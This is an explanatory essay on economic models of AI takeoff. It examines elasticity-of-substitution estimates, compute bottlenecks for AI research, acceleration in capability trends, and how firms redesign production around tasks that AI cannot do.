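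This matters most for a software loop with a fixed stock of chips. Growing compute sped up past software progress, and the fixed-chips scenario removes that growth but keeps the value of r that it helped to produce. If a fifth of past software progress depended on larger training runs, an r of 1.25 would fall to the loop's threshold. Davidson based his estimate on image recognition rather than language models, so the size of the correction is unclear, but calibrating to past data fairly clearly makes the forecast too fast in this scenario.

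Accelerants can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the innovations they tested, they got 21.7-fold, but the actual gain from using them all together was 7.9-fold. Someone who forecasts progress by multiplying the gains from ten promising ideas could overestimate the total in the same way, even if every individual estimate is right.

### The acceleration of 2024

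Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, provide a more recent test of whether a trend includes the next paradigm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025, roughly 90% faster.

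The estimate rests on only 17 record-setting models. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between the two rates and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. Two straight lines fitted better than a single line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the test, but Epoch AI didn't compare them with a smooth exponential curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the cause of the acceleration using four measures of progress. Three had accelerated: the index, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and a combined mathematics score. For these three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models described the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

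Reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Over the same few months, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easier because a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, which used an unusual set of machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

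*General capability*, a forum post, raises a more basic objection. It compares the index to IQ because the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions, so an extra ten points needn't mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. A different scale could turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. METR's measure partly avoids this problem because it uses the time people need for a task, and Epoch AI found that its growth sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

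The index hasn't accelerated again since then. Epoch AI puts the rise at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The lower figure probably understates how fast AI would have improved without reasoning models, because developers moved much of their effort to them. The best score rose by about 15 points a year, from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead.

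The earlier trend didn't include this paradigm. Extrapolating 8.3 points a year from April 2024 would have given a score of 166 in late 2028, about two years too late. This is evidence that missing accelerants can matter, at least for the kinds of task the index measures.

### Counting a paradigm twice

Adding a new paradigm to a forecast can double-count progress, depending on the trend the forecast starts from. The trend of 8.3 points a year predates reasoning models, so adding a paradigm of that size to it doesn't double-count. From March 2023 to September 2026, the best score rose by about 11.5 points a year. That average already includes one major change of paradigm in three and a half years, so extending it assumes that similar changes will continue at the same rate. Adding another is justified only if breakthroughs will be larger or more frequent than that.

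In a model like Davidson's, more research by AI doesn't by itself justify adding a separate speedup for new paradigms. His r already includes the gains from any paradigms that researchers find along the way, so if AI multiplies research effort, those gains also come faster in the model. A separate speedup makes sense only if AI is better than people at finding new paradigms with the same amount of effort.

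The past rate of breakthroughs is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gains up to 2023 to two changes. If such changes arrive at random, two in eleven years is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 per eleven years. Calibration can absorb the average effect of breakthroughs, but two examples are too few to predict with much confidence when the next one will come.

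The rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 is harder to interpret, because some of that speed may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold, but one that already uses half can at most double it. The index showed no slowdown up to September 2026. If progress does slow, a forecast of 14 points a year will be correct only if another new paradigm restores that rate.

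## Estimates of how far inputs can replace one another

Past data can also help show how strong weak links are, because economists can try to use it to measure σ. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which gives a 2.7-fold gain in the earlier ten-task example, while Davidson sets it at two thirds, which gives a 100-fold gain. Economists have published thousands of estimates of σ between capital and labour, but hardly any for the inputs to AI research.

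### How economists estimate σ

A firm that wants to keep its costs down uses more machines per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If relative wages rise by 10% and firms respond with 5% more machines per worker, σ is about 0.5. If they respond with 20% more, σ is about 2.

This works only if technology affects both inputs equally. If one worker gradually comes to do the work of two, firms change their mix of inputs even when prices stay the same. The full relationship is:

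growth of K/L = σ · growth of w/r + (1 − σ) · (growth of labour's productivity − growth of capital's productivity)

Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, reports that in US private business from 1987 to 2021, capital per worker (K/L) grew by 1.7% a year and the wage relative to the cost of using capital (w/r) grew by 0.9%. If technology is ignored, dividing the first rate by the second gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.9. But a σ of 0.5 fits the same two numbers if labour's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's, and a σ of 0.3 fits if the gap was 2.0 points.

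Economists have known since the 1970s that observed prices and quantities alone can't separate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from changes in technology, so every estimate needs an extra assumption. Young assumes that random shocks to the productivity of capital, labour and intermediate goods are unrelated to one another. Using data on 61 industries, he estimates that σ between capital and labour is around 0.5. Jones and Tonetti cite an earlier version of his paper for a range of 0.4 to 0.5.

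When Young fixes each input's share of income at its average, a σ of 0.59 and a σ of 1.42 fit the data equally well, so the evidence for a σ below one comes only from variation in those shares. He also re-estimates the model without assuming that the shocks are unrelated, but he keeps the elasticities fixed, so this can't confirm the value of σ.

By the arithmetic above, a σ of 0.5 also implies that capital's productivity fell by about 0.9% a year, even though machines plainly improved over those decades. Only a σ above 1.38 avoids a fall. Young attributes the implied fall to machines taking over more tasks. A given amount of capital then had to cover more of them, so each unit looked less productive.

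Most other research also puts σ below one. Young cites a review by Gechert and colleagues that covers 121 studies and 3,186 estimates, and three quarters of the estimates are below one. He reports that the review's corrections for publication bias give about 0.5, while Jones and Tonetti cite the same review for a mean of 0.3. The difference may arise because the review also examines choices of method.

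### From capital and labour to tasks

The σ in a model of weak links measures how easily one task can replace another, and none of these figures measures that directly. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. Tasks that people do become more expensive, so the economy uses a little less of them. If σ between tasks is 0.3, this raises capital per worker by about 3%. Firms also hand a few tasks over to machines, because machines can now do them more cheaply than people. If that raises capital per worker by another 2%, the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.5, although the elasticity between tasks is still 0.3.

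Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper limit on σ between tasks. This supports a low value, but not 0.3 in particular. If the upper limit is 0.5, then 0.1 and 0.4 are as compatible with it as 0.3 is.

Young's estimate may not be an upper limit. In his equations, a transfer of tasks to machines counts as a change in the productivity of capital and labour, so the σ that remains may describe substitution between tasks. If so, the best estimate for weak links is about 0.5, and 0.3 is too low.

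Jones and Tonetti's second piece of evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. When σ is below one, an input that becomes very cheap earns a smaller share of income, because people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Computers' share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously.

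The fall is small for a σ of 0.3. If computing had become a thousand times cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000 and firms had found no new uses for it, its share of income would have fallen more than a hundredfold at that σ. Under the same assumptions, a fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.95. Firms did find new uses, so the true σ is probably lower, but we can't tell from the income share how much lower.

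Substitution with labour also depends on the kind of capital. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian estimates that in European countries the elasticity with labour is above one for information technology and intellectual property together, and below one for traditional capital. AI looks more like the first group. But these are again elasticities between capital and labour, so a high figure may mean that firms can easily hand tasks to software, not that one task easily replaces another.

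The next table shows how much the results change when only σ varies. It uses Jones and Tonetti's formulas and assumes automation continues at its historical rate. The second column gives the immediate rise in GDP if all cognitive work became free and unlimited. Growth eventually explodes if the income feedback Φ is above one.

| σ between tasks | Rise in GDP from unlimited cognitive work | Φ | Long-run growth |
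|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.80 | Settles at about 4% a year |
| 0.3 | 19% | 0.98 | Rises very slowly, with no explosion |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.30 | Explodes after about 170 years |
| 0.75 | 238% | 2.43 | Explodes after about 35 years |

Φ passes one when σ is only 0.32, so the forecast that growth never explodes on historical patterns is extremely sensitive to σ. The forecast of slow growth this century is less sensitive. By the same rough formula, an explosion within 100 years requires a σ of at least 0.58, which is above Young's estimate but below Davidson's two thirds. The dates are approximate because a different σ would also change what the historical data imply about other parts of the model.

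### Researchers and computing power

Whether AI can replace people across research tasks is a separate question from whether more thinking, by people or AI, can replace computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the first with a σ below one and leaves the second for later work, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion apply only if experiments don't run short of compute.

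*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate for the second question. Whitfill and Wu's data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 contain 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They compared each company's research compute per employee with its wages relative to the rental price of AI chips.

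Some of the data are rough. The headcounts include operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Most importantly, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The first specification treats compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 28% more compute per employee. At this value, researchers can replace compute so easily that a shortage of chips never stops progress.

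The second specification treats experiments close to the size of the largest models as the input. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

The results differ because the price of compute per operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If operations become ten times cheaper but the largest model needs a hundred times as many, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This suggests that compute can readily replace other inputs if it is measured in operations, which were getting cheaper, but that other inputs cannot easily replace it if it is measured in large experiments, which were getting more expensive.

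Neither estimate is convincing. Adding the size of training runs to the equation changes σ completely, which wouldn't happen if the first specification were right. The assumption about research compute is a bigger problem for the second specification. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, so the data contain no real variation in one of the two inputs.

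The first estimate is also less stable than the second. A different way of calculating the price of compute lowers the first σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the inputs from substitutes to complements, although Whitfill and Wu call their robustness checks qualitatively similar. Using only data from 2020 onwards, the first σ is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The second σ stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all their checks. Changing technology is a problem here as well. If companies learned that large models worked better just as compute became cheaper, the first specification would attribute the whole increase in compute to its price and overestimate σ.

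We can turn each estimate into a ceiling on research speed. If compute stays fixed and accounts for a share c of research costs, unlimited researchers raise research effort by at most a factor of (1/c)^(σ/(1 − σ)) when σ is below one. Nobody outside the companies knows c very well, so the table gives two values.

| σ between researchers and compute | Ceiling if compute is half of costs | Ceiling if compute is a fifth of costs |
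|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first specification) | None | None |
| 0.89 (first, with a different compute price) | 325-fold | About 680,000-fold |
| 0.67 (Davidson's value between tasks, for comparison) | 4-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.13 (second, highest of the checks) | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0 (second specification, rounded up from −0.10) | No speedup | No speedup |

Duplicated work would lower these figures. At Davidson's default discount, a fourfold rise in effort speeds up progress only 2.6-fold.

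Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software-only explosion is implausible for any σ below one. Research effort then has a ceiling, so growth could explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion. But that condition is for infinite growth, and a takeoff can matter without being infinite. A team working 325 times as fast would do 27 years of research in a month. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends far more on whether σ is 0.89 or 0.13 than on whether it is above or below one.

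More recent work hasn't narrowed the range. Ho and Whitfill (2025) also discuss experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites that discussion along with work by Whitfill and Wu, who are two of its nine authors. It also lists each input's share of research spending among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could resolve. That share is c in the formula, and halving it can make the ceiling several times higher.

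Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the feedback loop without choosing a value for σ. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers reportedly gain from AI, they roughly estimate that the actual increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. The estimate covers only the effect of a small improvement with today's mix of people, AI and chips, so it doesn't imply any particular ceiling.

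### From a doubling to a thousandfold

Takeoff models apply σ to changes far larger than any in the data used to estimate it. American capital per worker grew 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2021, a total increase by a factor of about 1.8. Young assumes only that the elasticities were constant within that range. In a takeoff model, the number of researchers might grow a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same.

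Small changes in an input have similar effects on output under different values of σ. With two inputs of equal weight, doubling one of them raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 43% if σ is 1.2, so an economist with imperfect data could easily confuse the two values. Multiplying the same input by a thousand doubles output in the first case and raises it 81-fold in the second.

The data on AI companies cover much larger changes, but compute per researcher rose over the period they cover, 2014 to 2024. In a software-only takeoff it would fall, because AI would add huge numbers of researchers to a fixed stock of chips. Treating σ as constant means assuming that companies can adapt to a shortage of compute as easily as they adapted to a growing supply, and no company in the data faced a shortage on anything like the scale of a takeoff.

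There are good reasons to expect σ to fall when one input is very scarce relative to the other. Researchers who are short of compute can choose their experiments more carefully and run smaller ones, but these savings may run out. Suppose the number of findings equals the square root of the product of researchers and compute, which is a σ of one, and each finding also needs a final test that uses a tenth of a unit of compute. A lab with one researcher and one unit of compute produces one finding. With 100 researchers it produces ten, as the square root predicts. With 1,000 researchers it still produces ten instead of 32, because the tests take all the compute. The lab could not have predicted this limit from the data on the first hundredfold increase.

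Cunningham and colleagues describe a different weakening, in which AI adds less and less to research as some other input becomes scarce. A CES function already includes this effect, which occurs even when σ is constant, provided it is below one. The CES ceiling would be too high only if σ itself fell.

Over longer periods, σ may rise instead. Young's estimates come from year-to-year changes, and a firm that can't do without a particular kind of worker this year may reorganise its production within ten years. Firms kept finding new uses for computers, for example, so computers' share of income fell only slightly despite an enormous drop in price.

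*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) extends this argument. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, but here machines improve as production generates data. Once the economy can also accumulate capital, substitution within tasks eventually matters more than the weak links between them, and growth explodes.

"Eventually" may be a long time. Farboodi and colleagues find that, with a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks people do declines according to a power law. If that share fell from 10% to 1% between year 10 and year 100, it would not reach 0.1% until year 1,000. Accumulating capital speeds up the decline, but the result is still about the distant future and gives little reason to use a high σ for a three-year takeoff.

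The two arguments are compatible, because one is about the size of a change and the other is about the time available to adapt to it. If AI labour increased a thousandfold over fifty years, firms would have time to rebuild their factories and laboratories around it, but if the same increase took three years, they would mostly have to use it with the factories, chips and procedures that already exist. If both arguments are right, a model with a single σ estimated from ordinary annual data will tend to overstate the speed of fast takeoffs and understate the speed of slow ones.

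## Redesigning production around tasks AI cannot do

Growth models with a fixed list of tasks assume that the economy will always need every task on the list, but real firms often change the list. A restaurant that can't find anyone to wash dishes could automate the task with a robot that scrubs plates as a person would, change the procedure by installing a dishwasher that uses jets of hot water, or remove the need for washing by serving food in paper boxes. How long a bottleneck lasts depends on whether firms can do any of these things, and how quickly.

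### Telephone operators and factory motors

Automating a task can take a long time even after the machine exists. Telephone operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the largest American firm for most of the twentieth century. Mechanical call switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T only began adopting it in the late 1910s, and the full change took nearly a century. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay to the operators' links with nearly every other part of the business. AT&T had to adapt both the switches and its own organisation before it could start. They also found that automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets.

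Factories first used electric motors to do an old task in a new way. In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, that replaced its steam engines with electric motors in the basement. One of these motors drove 1,200 looms, but the mill still needed the shafts and belts.

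Later, factories put a separate motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. This eliminated some tasks, such as tightening belts and filling the thousands of drip oilers that kept a large plant's shafts turning. Managers could also arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows along a shaft, so workers spent less time moving materials.

This redesign was worth far more than the savings on power. According to Devine, driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of production costs, probably closer to a twentieth. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that free and unlimited power would have raised output by only 2% to 5%. If all the freed workers and equipment had moved to other tasks, the gain would have been 8% to 16%. Yet according to a 1901 summary of their reports, manufacturers often found that electric drive raised output by 20% to 30% or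 more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

Those reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to adopt motors, so they may overstate the typical gain. But they show how a ceiling based on one task's share of costs can be too low, because the formula holds the rest of production fixed and the motors let firms change it.

The gains took decades to arrive. Factories first used electric motors in about 1884. Motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% in the following decade. Electrification was not the only change in those years, so it can't account for all of the increase.

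Much of the delay came from existing buildings. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David's explanation that it didn't pay to replace factories that still worked. If factories last 40 years and owners redesign them only when they wear out, only a quarter will have changed after ten years. One shoe factory in Maine still used line shafts in 1962. Offices should be able to change faster because they have less equipment to replace, but AT&T's experience suggests that the organisation can be just as hard to change.

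### Rigid techniques and a choice between them

Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as a shared motor, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, but it let the same workers produce more. Economists use this kind of choice to explain why inputs can replace one another more easily in the long run than in the short run.

Suppose a firm has 100 hours of human work and 100 units of AI work. Its current technique uses one hour of human work and one unit of AI work for each unit of output, so it produces 100 units. If AI work becomes eight times as plentiful, output stays at 100 because the firm has no more human hours. The elasticity of substitution σ is zero for this technique.

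Suppose the firm also knows a technique that needs only half an hour of human work but four units of AI work per unit of output. At first this is useless, because 100 units of AI work would produce only 25 units of output. With 400 units of AI work, the firm does best by using both techniques, and produces about 143. With 800, it can switch completely to the new technique and produce 200.

The last column of the table shows the hypothetical case where engineers keep finding techniques like this. Each new technique uses eight times as much AI work per human hour as the one before and doubles output per human hour.

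| Units of AI work | Output with one technique | Output with two techniques | Output with a continuing series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 143 | 143 |
| 800 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 6,400 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 51,200 | 100 | 200 | 800 |

With two techniques, the first eightfold increase in AI work doubles output, as it would in a CES function with equal weights and a σ of about 0.6. After that, output stops rising. With the continuing series, output grows roughly as the cube root of AI work and has no ceiling, as in a Cobb–Douglas function (σ = 1). Economists call the curve showing the best available output for each combination of inputs an envelope. It can be much more flexible than any of the techniques that form it.

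Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that this could happen across a whole industry. Even if every firm uses inputs in fixed proportions, total output can follow a Cobb–Douglas function, as long as the firms' input requirements follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few firms are far more efficient than the rest. Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to ideas in 2005. In his model, each idea is a production technique, and firms choose the best one they have found. Capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other in the short run, but σ rises to one in the long run.

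That last result depends on Jones's assumptions about which techniques people discover. He assumes that how well a technique uses labour is independent of how well it uses capital. *A New Class of Production Functions and an Argument Against Purely Labor-Augmenting Technical Change* allows the two to be related and derives a wider family of functions, which includes CES. The theory gives a good reason to expect σ to rise over time, but no particular reason to expect it to reach one.

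How long firms take to redesign production depends on the cost of switching technologies. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015), in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*, model firms that can choose among technologies but pay adjustment costs to switch. Capital and labour can then be complements in the short run, even if firms have many more options in the long run.

The continuing series also assumes that someone finds a new technique each time the amount of AI work grows eightfold. If nobody does, the firm is stuck at 200 units.

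### New procedures and new tasks

Jones and Tonetti already allow for new procedures. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, but first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with GPS-guided tractors. In the model, farmers use whichever procedure is cheapest, so inventing a better one has the same effect as making workers or machines more productive at the same task. The historical estimates already include the gains from past changes of procedure, so adding an ordinary rate of such changes to the forecast would count those gains twice.

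But the model has no way for a firm to drop a task, and dropping one can raise output far more than getting better at it. Take the earlier example of ten equal tasks, with σ at 0.3 and workers who can't move between them. If AI makes nine of the tasks 100 times as productive, output rises to only 2.7 times its original level. Doubling people's productivity at the tenth task would then raise output to 5.4 times the original level, while redesigning the product so that it doesn't need that task would raise it to about 100 times.

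The redesigned product may be worse, but even if customers valued each unit only a tenth as much as the old version, total output would still be worth about ten times its original value, compared with 2.7 times without the redesign. The tighter a bottleneck becomes, the more quality a firm can give up to avoid it and still come out ahead. Data from a period when the bottleneck was mild would not show how much quality firms would give up when it was severe.

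New tasks, such as repairing computers or entering data into spreadsheets, can have the opposite effect. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, an additional essential task could easily reduce output. For instance, if an economy spreads the same workers over eleven equal tasks instead of ten, output falls by about 13% when σ is 0.3 and the CES formula adds one term for each task. About nine percentage points come from having fewer workers on each task, and the rest comes from output depending on one more essential task.

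Firms wouldn't choose to add a task without getting something in return. They took on computer repair because computers saved them more work than they created. A new task is more likely to reduce output when firms have no choice, for example if cyberattacks force every company to hire more security staff. The fixed list of tasks therefore leaves out a possible accelerant, when firms remove old tasks, and a possible friction, when circumstances impose new ones.

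Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new products that require new tasks. They found it much more complicated, with many of the same predictions, so they used the simpler model and left the other version for future work.

### More time for the remaining tasks

AI can also relieve a bottleneck indirectly, by giving people more time to spend on it. Gans and Goldfarb study this in an O-ring model, where output depends on the product of the tasks' qualities. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

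Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and each task takes four hours to do perfectly. If the worker spends two hours on each, every task has a quality of 0.5, and the product has a quality of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality of 0.5, the worker can spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of the others. Their quality rises to two thirds, and the product's quality more than doubles, to about 0.15. Even a machine that did its task at a quality of 0.25 would raise the product's quality by nearly a fifth.

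If machines take over two of the four tasks at a quality of 0.5 each, the worker can do the other two perfectly, and the product's quality reaches 0.25. Giving a third task to a machine would halve that to 0.125, because the worker already does the remaining task perfectly and can't use the extra time to improve it. In this example, the firm does best when the worker keeps half the tasks.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, partial automation can also raise workers' income, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They argue that when tasks are complements, common measures of "exposure" to AI overstate how much work people lose, because they add up the risk of automation task by task.

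However, workers don't always move their time to the remaining tasks. *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) considers jobs in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones. A doctor might learn things from taking a patient's history that help with the diagnosis, and so continue to do both even if AI can take the history. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because using the machines fully becomes worthwhile.

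Managers may have to intervene as well. When one bank introduced an app that automated steps such as identity checks, branch staff had much more free time but did not move on to more complex services. The bank started a separate programme in January 2021 to get them to do so.

### Tasks that are hard to remove

Some tasks exist because the law requires them. If a qualified person must approve every loan, a bank can make the paperwork easier to review, but it can't drop the approval unless legislators change the rule. Suppose approval takes 5% of the working time each loan needs today. Even if AI does everything else instantly, each worker can handle at most twenty times as many loans. That would still be a large gain, so a legal requirement is a serious bottleneck only if it takes a lot of time or too few people are qualified to meet it.

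Other tasks have value because a person does them. A football league could replace its players with robots, but many fans would lose interest. Such tasks limit growth only to the extent that people want more of these services as they get richer and won't accept substitutes. Recorded music, for example, is in some ways a poor substitute for a concert, but it lets one performance reach millions of listeners.

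Physical processes with fixed durations, by contrast, delay an increase in output without limiting its size. Better software cannot shorten the time a twelve-year-old whisky takes to mature, but a distiller can fill ten times as many barrels now and sell ten times as much whisky in twelve years. Such delays matter more inside a feedback loop, as when research depends on some experiments that take a fixed time.

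A redesign can also create a new bottleneck. Suppose a report takes nine hours to draft and one hour to check. If AI drafts it instantly, the same staff can produce ten times as many reports, but they will spend all their time checking. Any further gain then requires speeding up the checks or doing without them.

### Finding a redesign and putting it into practice

Better AI might help firms find new ways to work, but the history of electrification suggests that factories needed more than good ideas. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged factories to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor. By 1895 some engineers wanted a separate motor for every tool. Yet electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of factory power until about 1920.

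Suppose an AI system had given factory owners a complete plan for unit drive in 1884, eleven years before those engineers proposed it. If the steps after 1895 had still taken 34 years, electrification would have reached its 1929 level in 1918, 34 years after 1884 instead of 45. This estimate is rough because motors improved a great deal during those years, and AI might have sped up those improvements too.

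Owners also learned a lot from using the motors. Devine quotes an engineer at an electrical company who said many factories had bought motors to save coal and then found "indirect savings". A good simulation might have predicted some of these, but it would have needed accurate information about how each factory worked, including problems its managers had never thought to record.

AI could speed up more of a redesign when the work is mostly software. Within a few days, it could propose a new way to process invoices, write the program and test it on last year's invoices. A hospital redesigning its wards would still need time for building work, approvals and staff training. If planning takes six months and everything else takes two years, instant planning shortens the project by only a fifth.

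### Inserting AI or rebuilding the workflow

Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* reports that most organisations have so far used AI for individual tasks such as drafting emails. It also explains a theory by Demirer and colleagues, who argue that reorganising whole sequences of work brings larger gains. Their main reason is that a person can check the result of several AI steps once, at the end, instead of after each one.

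In a simplified example, a job has three consecutive steps, each of which takes a person an hour. Asking AI to do a step and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and if the AI fails, the person has to ask and check again. If the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, using it separately for each step takes an average of 67 minutes in total, compared with 180 minutes by hand. If the AI does all three steps in a row and the person checks only the final result, each attempt still takes 20 minutes. All three steps succeed together 73% of the time, so the job takes an average of 27 minutes.

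Rebuilding the workflow is not always better. With a success rate of 50%, separate checks take 120 minutes in total, while the combined version takes 160 because it fails so often. The best arrangement changes as AI improves:

- Below a success rate of 33%, the person should do everything by hand.
- Between 33% and 50%, the person should use AI for each step and check every result.
- Between 50% and 62%, the AI should do two steps in a row before the person checks, and the other step separately.
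- Above 62%, the AI should do all three steps before the person checks.

An improvement from 20% to 30% therefore has no effect on output, while a later one can change how the whole of the work is organised. Measuring AI's benefits while firms were still checking every step would underestimate what the same firms could gain later. That later gain would be an accelerant missing from a takeoff model.

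*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that gradual improvements in technology can noticeably change which tasks belong to which job, but that this rearrangement saves very little. If the old division of work was already close to the best one, a small adjustment can't improve it much. Larger, sudden reorganisations happen when the number of jobs changes or when standard interfaces make it easier to pass work along.

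The closest evidence from 2026 compares occupations rather than firms. Demirer and colleagues combined official occupation descriptions with ratings of which tasks AI could do and data on how people used Anthropic's AI models. They found that the steps people gave to AI tended to come one after another. Among occupations with the same share of steps that AI could do, AI did less of the work where those steps were scattered. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the steps next to them.

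These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show that rebuilt workflows produce more, because the data record where people used AI, not how much their firms gained. Demirer and colleagues also used a GPT model to put each occupation's steps in order, so any mistakes it made about how people work would affect the results.

Inserting AI into an existing task can also be the right choice. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of automating 420 tasks that involve visual judgement, such as inspecting products. Good accuracy was often fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy could cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest option was often to let AI do part of a task and leave the difficult cases to people.

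Li and colleagues estimate that a firm building its own system could profitably automate work worth only about 11% of the wages spent on these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one AI service can spread its development costs across the whole economy. The estimates come from a model of computer vision, and language models may have different costs. But if the estimates are broadly right, many firms will keep some human work in most of their tasks, and redesigning the process around a single missing ability would not be enough to remove the bottleneck.

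## Redesigning research around experiments, compute and human judgement

A bottleneck in a bank or a restaurant reduces economic output, but one in AI research also weakens the feedback loop that drives a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the effects of its links. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 1% more capable, and that in turn speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.8%, the loop's strength is 0.8. Earlier discoveries may also help directly with later ones, which might add 0.3, for a total of 1.1. As long as the total is above one, progress accelerates without any extra people or chips.

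If some shortage halves AI's contribution to research, the total falls to 0.7 and growth slows instead. A two-year approval process in hospitals, by contrast, affects the loop only by changing how much money is available for chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the inputs that could run short are human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers.

### Can better experiments replace more chips?

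Compute for experiments has attracted the most debate. Sceptics argue that nobody can tell whether a new training method works without trying it, so a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would mostly wait for results. Tom Davidson answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note.

Davidson begins with his opponents' numbers. Researchers at Epoch AI took an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and applied it to AI research. With that value, and equal weights for compute and researchers in the CES formula, unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could speed up software progress at most about sixfold. The economic estimates Davidson has heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's.

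Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, partly because most of them come from small changes over short periods. He thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could plausibly plan the changes that quickly, but a lab also has to test which new way of working is better, and those tests run on the same chips.

Economists also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. If they are right, the ceiling must be higher than sixfold, because matching the top employee would already reach that and AI could surpass everyone. But these are eight people's guesses about a hypothetical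 lab.

Davidson's most important premise is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability, so software progress eases the compute shortage that was supposed to stop it. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller runs. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

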